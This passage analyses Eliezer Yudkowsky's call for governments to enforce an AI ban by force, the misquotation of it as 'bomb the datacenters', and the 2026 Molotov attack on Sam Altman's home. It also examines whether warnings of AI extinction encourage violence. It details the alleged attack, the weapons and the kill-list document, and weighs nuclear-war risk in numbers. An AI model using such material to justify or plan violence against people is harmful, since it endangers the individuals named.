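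He and Soares kept this position in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would want to join a ban, but that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They write that signatories may need to use military force against a determined holdout, and that saving humanity would justify "even war" if that country escalated. They cite the June 2025 American strike on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. The page discusses only what governments should do, not private attacks.

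Clear threats can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but they help less when a government understands the threat and thinks it's a bluff. A country that doesn't believe in the danger from AI may also think its rivals just want to deny it a valuable technology. Iran and Iraq, unlike North Korea, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely a strike is to start a nuclear war and how much it would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose that a full nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people, and that a strike has a 5% chance of starting one. The strike would then cause 250 million deaths on average, and to save as many lives it would have to lower the chance of human extinction by just over three percentage points. Someone who thinks the data centre will almost certainly produce a superintelligence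 that kills everyone could easily believe that it would. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10% would have to believe that nearly a third of that risk comes from this one building. Counting future generations strengthens the case for the strike, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. These numbers are the same whether or not the strike is legal, and people who think Yudkowsky's forecast is far too gloomy have good reason to think his policy is reckless.

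### "Bombing" and "nuking" data centres

Yudkowsky complains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that opponents invented a quotation in which he called for "bombing datacenters". TIME had given him only a day to write the article, but he thought he had worded the actual sentence carefully. He says it should have been clear, even out of context, that he meant states protecting an existing ban, not "some guy with a truck bomb".

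He is right that he did not write those words, and anyone who attributes them to him in quotation marks is misquoting him. They are less outrageous as a paraphrase, since an airstrike on a building is a bombing. But the paraphrase leaves out that governments would carry out the strike, and only to stop someone from breaking a worldwide ban. Achiam called him Eliezer "Bomb the Datacenters" Yudkowsky, which makes a conditional policy sound like an instruction to anyone listening. Solana's headline has the same fault, although his article quotes the original sentence.

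The claim that Yudkowsky proposed "nuking" data centres is false. In his clarification of 31 March 2023, he explained that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation by the country whose data centre was hit. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and in 2026 he added that a conventional missile would be enough to destroy a data centre.

Still, the original passage was easy to misread. One of its defenders on the Forum at first thought enforcement could plausibly include nuclear weapons, and retracted this after the clarification. When Yudkowsky quoted the passage back to his critics, he replaced part of it with an ellipsis. The omitted part included his statement that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He doesn't call for a nuclear strike there, but he does treat nuclear war as the lesser evil, which is much more alarming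 than accepting "some risk".

### Readers who might not wait

The difference between lawful and unlawful force is a good answer to the charge that Yudkowsky called for private attacks. He asked governments to act, and he had reasons for wanting only governments to do it. But this distinction protects people only if readers know about it, and the TIME article contained no warning against private violence, though he could easily have added one in a sentence. He explained the difference on Twitter the next day, but many of the magazine's readers would never have seen that. Few of them would have known about the warning against desperate acts in his 2022 post either.

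His critics were also partly responsible for what people heard. In his first clarification, Yudkowsky wrote that treating a call for law as a call for violence "may even encourage actual terrorism", a complaint similar to Ngo's about Achiam. Someone who knows only the slogan "bomb the data centres" has not heard about the treaty or the governments. By 2026 Yudkowsky was himself warning at length against violence, telling young people who saw themselves as humanity's defenders not to let anyone goad them into it.

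## Whether talk of doom leads to violence

Achiam and Solana warned in 2023 that Yudkowsky's language would get somebody killed. At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. The fire hurt nobody. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. He had written about AI and human extinction, and within days people were arguing over whether those who warn of extinction shared the blame.

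### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Federal prosecutors say Moreno-Gama travelled to California to kill Altman. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he hit the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say that in it he called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, admitted an attempt on Altman's life and asked others to join him. The criminal complaint also quotes him on "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

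He faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder. The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to all of them on 5 May.

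The prosecution and defence disagree about Moreno-Gama's state of mind. At a bail hearing described in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks arranging a car, a gun, ammunition and kerosene. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had no criminal history, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in custody as a danger to the public.

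In June, police were trying to identify a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. If she did help him, the common account of a lone young man radicalised by the internet would need revising.

On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence was not pursuing this for now. She also said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet decided whether there was enough evidence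 for a trial or whether he was guilty.

### What he said about Yudkowsky

The best evidence of influence predates the attack. In late January, Andy Mills, a journalist at Longview Investigations, interviewed Moreno-Gama for a podcast about AI. Mills's colleagues had noticed Moreno-Gama on a Discord server called Stop AI, where he asked whether he would be banned for talking about violence. In a private message, he told them he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He meant Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024.

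Moreno-Gama told Mills that "what really got me into it" was the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. He had followed these debates on YouTube and thought their opponents rarely had good answers. Dee writes in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* that Moreno-Gama recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to his Instagram followers four months before the attack. His tie to Yudkowsky's ideas is therefore direct, and he described part of it himself. But neither the interview nor the prosecutors' public summary mentions the 2022 post, and there is no known evidence that he had read it.

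He also gave Mills a version of Yudkowsky's practical argument against violence. He said no when asked whether someone should kill Altman, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". In the longer exchange published as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), he said that people should exhaust peaceful means first and that killing executives was "not practical". But when Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he answered "no comment".

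If the charges are true, the practical argument restrained him for less than three months. The document may suggest why. Prosecutors say he asked others to join him, and someone who expects imitators can reject the objection that one person makes no difference. He had already told Mills he found it interesting that so many people "were able to excuse" what Mangione did. A purely practical argument against violence doesn't rule it out for someone who expects it to work.

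Moreno-Gama also allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and "show that I am fully sincere in my message". Solana and other critics had treated violence as the test of whether AI doomers mean what they say. Nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama read those taunts, but he seems to have accepted the same test.

### How close he was to PauseAI

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other role in the group. In early December he wrote there that "we are close to midnight" and that the time had come to act. A moderator replied that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) gives the group's account and extracts from his Substack. In one essay, "A Eulogy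 for Man", he blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for the race to build AI and praised a warrior willing to kill as well as die for ideas.

*From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* gives a harsher account. It appeared on Garry's List, a political site founded by Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator. The article says that Moreno-Gama "held six community roles within PauseAI" and presents these as proof that he "wasn't a lone wolf". But a "role" on Discord can be just a label on a user's account, which might reconcile the claim with PauseAI's statement. Thirty-four messages in two years, fewer than one and a half a month, is a weak connection for an organiser, though he may have read far more than he posted.

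### The argument over blame

Garry's List called the attack the "predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made the charge more carefully. She told Fortune, in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), that Yudkowsky and others keep describing extinction as imminent, and that nobody should be surprised if this drives a follower "to extreme action". She thought young, anxious followers were at particular risk. She agreed that Holly Elmore, a PauseAI leader, had never advocated violence, but objected that Elmore kept "raising the stakes about doom".

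Others went further and said the warnings themselves had to stop. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* quotes Shoshana Weissmann, who wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence. Mowshowitz pointed out that she offered no argument about whether the idea was true. He also objected to posts by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others, which he classed with calls to attack or jail people for their speech. Some critics dismissed the condemnations from AI safety groups as public relations. This charge is almost impossible to answer, because critics can dismiss any further condemnation the same way.

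PauseAI replied that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for" and that Altman deserved to be safe too. It added that without peaceful channels, people with legitimate fears were more likely to act alone. Mowshowitz accepted that the group was sincere and that nobody is responsible for everyone who posts on a public server. But he disliked its claim to be "that peaceful path", which he thought risked inflaming the situation further. He wrote that anyone who finds a violent person echoing their rhetoric should examine that rhetoric closely.

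His own proposal separates blame from forecasts. He wants people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if the speaker thinks that is accurate. He would still allow statements of probability, and would let anyone who believes it say that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, which he describes as "Not moral blame. Cause and effect."

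In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton raised a different problem with blaming the activists. Newton agreed that words have power and that Altman did not deserve to be attacked, but thought Altman's call for calm rang hollow from someone "who spent a decade sounding the alarm". Mills likewise noted that Moreno-Gama's estimate of the danger was similar to what many leading researchers had said, including the heads of some companies he allegedly targeted. In the interview, Moreno-Gama compared AI to a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. If hearing such numbers makes people violent, executives who repeat them are part of the cause. They may even provoke people more, since they say the technology could kill everyone but keep building it.

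People were assigning causes well before they had the facts. Within hours of the attack, Altman offered another possible explanation, a critical magazine profile that he called "incendiary". He later apologised for the word. Two days after the attack, a local newspaper reported a second attack on his home, after police had arrested two people for negligently firing a gun. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with him.

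### Did the ideas cause the attack?

His beliefs about extinction very probably shaped whom he allegedly attacked and how he explained it. His writings, his online posts and the list of AI executives all fit that explanation, and no other explains the choice of target nearly as well. It is much harder to say whether he would have hurt or threatened somebody without those beliefs.

The timing of his case does not settle whether talk of doom leads to violence. By his own account, he came across Yudkowsky's videos after ChatGPT appeared, while he was still at school. He joined PauseAI in 2024 and held these beliefs for well over a year without any known violence. Something else must have changed, and the defence says it was his mental health. But the PauseAI moderator warned him in December, and he had sent his message about "Luigi-ing" executives by January, both before he began seeing a psychiatrist,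 though people are often ill for some time before they seek treatment. Mills thought him "earnest" and "cogent" in January, but an interviewer's impression is not a medical assessment.

Mental illness and ideas can also contribute to violence together. A frightening forecast that leaves most people worried may affect someone in psychosis very differently. That would give writers a reason to think about vulnerable readers, but it would not make the forecast a sufficient cause of the crime or its author responsible for it.

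### Attacks with other motives

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. Gibson found a note reading "No Data Centers" under his doormat. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, discusses the two incidents together. Nothing in the note suggests that its writer feared human extinction, and people oppose data centres for many local reasons, such as electricity prices and water use.

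The article places both in a long record of violence against technology. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their 1811 campaign. The Earth Liberation Front burned property and destroyed genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs to scientists and airline executives over 17 years. Most of this violence would have happened even if nobody had predicted that AI would kill everyone. Mauro Lubrano, whose book *Stop the Machines* the article builds on, sorts grievances against technology into material ones about jobs and inequality, ontological ones about lost meaning and identity, and existential ones about threats to humanity or nature.

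Two recent episodes have some connection with people who did predict extinction. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after hearing that a former member of the protest group Stop AI might want to harm the company's staff. The tie to extinction beliefs is fairly strong, because the group's declared purpose is to prevent extinction. A threat was reported, but no attack followed, and the man had recently broken with the group, which says it is committed to nonviolence.

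The case of the "Zizians" is more serious, but its connection to talk of AI doom is weaker. Authorities have linked people associated with this small group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of two of its own associates. Several had moved in the same Californian circles as Yudkowsky's readers and worried about AI. But the dead also included a landlord in a dispute with his tenants, the parents of one associate, and a border patrol agent killed in a shootout after a traffic stop, none of whom worked on AI. The group also had unusual theories about the mind, a militant veganism and a habit of escalating conflicts, any of which explains the killings better than a forecast about superintelligence.

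### Why a few cases cannot give a rate

Suppose a million people believe AI will probably kill everyone, and one of them carries out an attack this year. The simplest estimate of the yearly rate is one in a million, but it rests on a single event. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40 million to about 1 in 180,000, a more than 200-fold range. The million is also a guess, since nobody has a good count of the people who hold this belief.

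A precise rate would still not show that the belief causes violence. To show that, researchers would need to compare believers with people of similar age, mental health and online habits who never came across the idea. If the second group attacked public figures just as often for other causes, talk of doom would be changing the targets without adding to the violence. Reporters can't supply this comparison by looking into the beliefs of people already under arrest, because they rarely investigate believers who haven't attacked anyone.

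A rise in attacks on AI companies would also be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that threats and attacks on public figures have increased across American politics, against both parties, which "requires a non-AI explanation". The rise could be part of that trend, or could come from fear of losing jobs.

*Beyond Misuse* acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances it describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. It argues that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and relies on research that separates the radicalisation of opinion from the radicalisation of action. This answer is sensible but gives little help in choosing between explanations, because we can't predict who will attack from a grievance that so many people share.

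### Softer language or plain speech

Jordyn Abrams proposes changing the language anyway. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, published in Tech Policy Press, Abrams argues that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise might not, and cites Kaczynski, whose manifesto opens by calling the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race. He is an imperfect precedent because his main complaint was that industrial society robs people of freedom and purpose, and he had been planting bombs for 17 years before newspapers published the manifesto. He shows that a man can justify murder with a story about technological disaster, but he wrote that story himself rather than being swayed by someone else's.

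If Abrams is right, threats and attacks should be more common among people who hear apocalyptic language than among equally worried people who hear the same risks described calmly. They should also become rarer around groups that tone down their language. Mowshowitz's proposal implies that the danger comes more narrowly from naming villains, so stating only a probability of extinction should do much less harm than calling an executive a murderer. What is known about Moreno-Gama fits Mowshowitz's view a little better, since his essays attacked the character of the people in charge and the alleged list named individuals. But someone who believes that a company is about to kill his family can work out whom to blame even if nobody names a villain.

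If the case for plain speech is right, driving talk of extinction off public forums should instead produce more lone attackers, and they would be harder to spot. PauseAI expects people with no peaceful outlet to be more dangerous, and *Beyond Misuse* likewise says that grievances have turned violent when legitimate channels seemed closed. It warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably make matters worse. Moreno-Gama is an awkward example for both sides. He had a peaceful group to join and a moderator who told him to stop, and if the charges are true, neither was enough to prevent an attack. But the moderator only saw his message because he was on a public server.

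Researchers could test part of this by giving randomly chosen readers different versions of the same warning and asking how far they would excuse an attack. The experiment would measure opinions, and very few people who excuse violence commit it. Campaigners could still learn from it whether words like "murderer" increase sympathy for attackers more than a stated probability does.

A campaigner who stops calling executives murderers loses almost nothing, even if the change turns out to prevent no attacks. Yudkowsky defended plain speech in 2022, arguing that people need to discuss the danger openly in order to survive it. Campaigners would give up that discussion entirely if they stopped mentioning extinction. Whether that would be a serious loss depends on how likely extinction is, which studies of violence can't determine.
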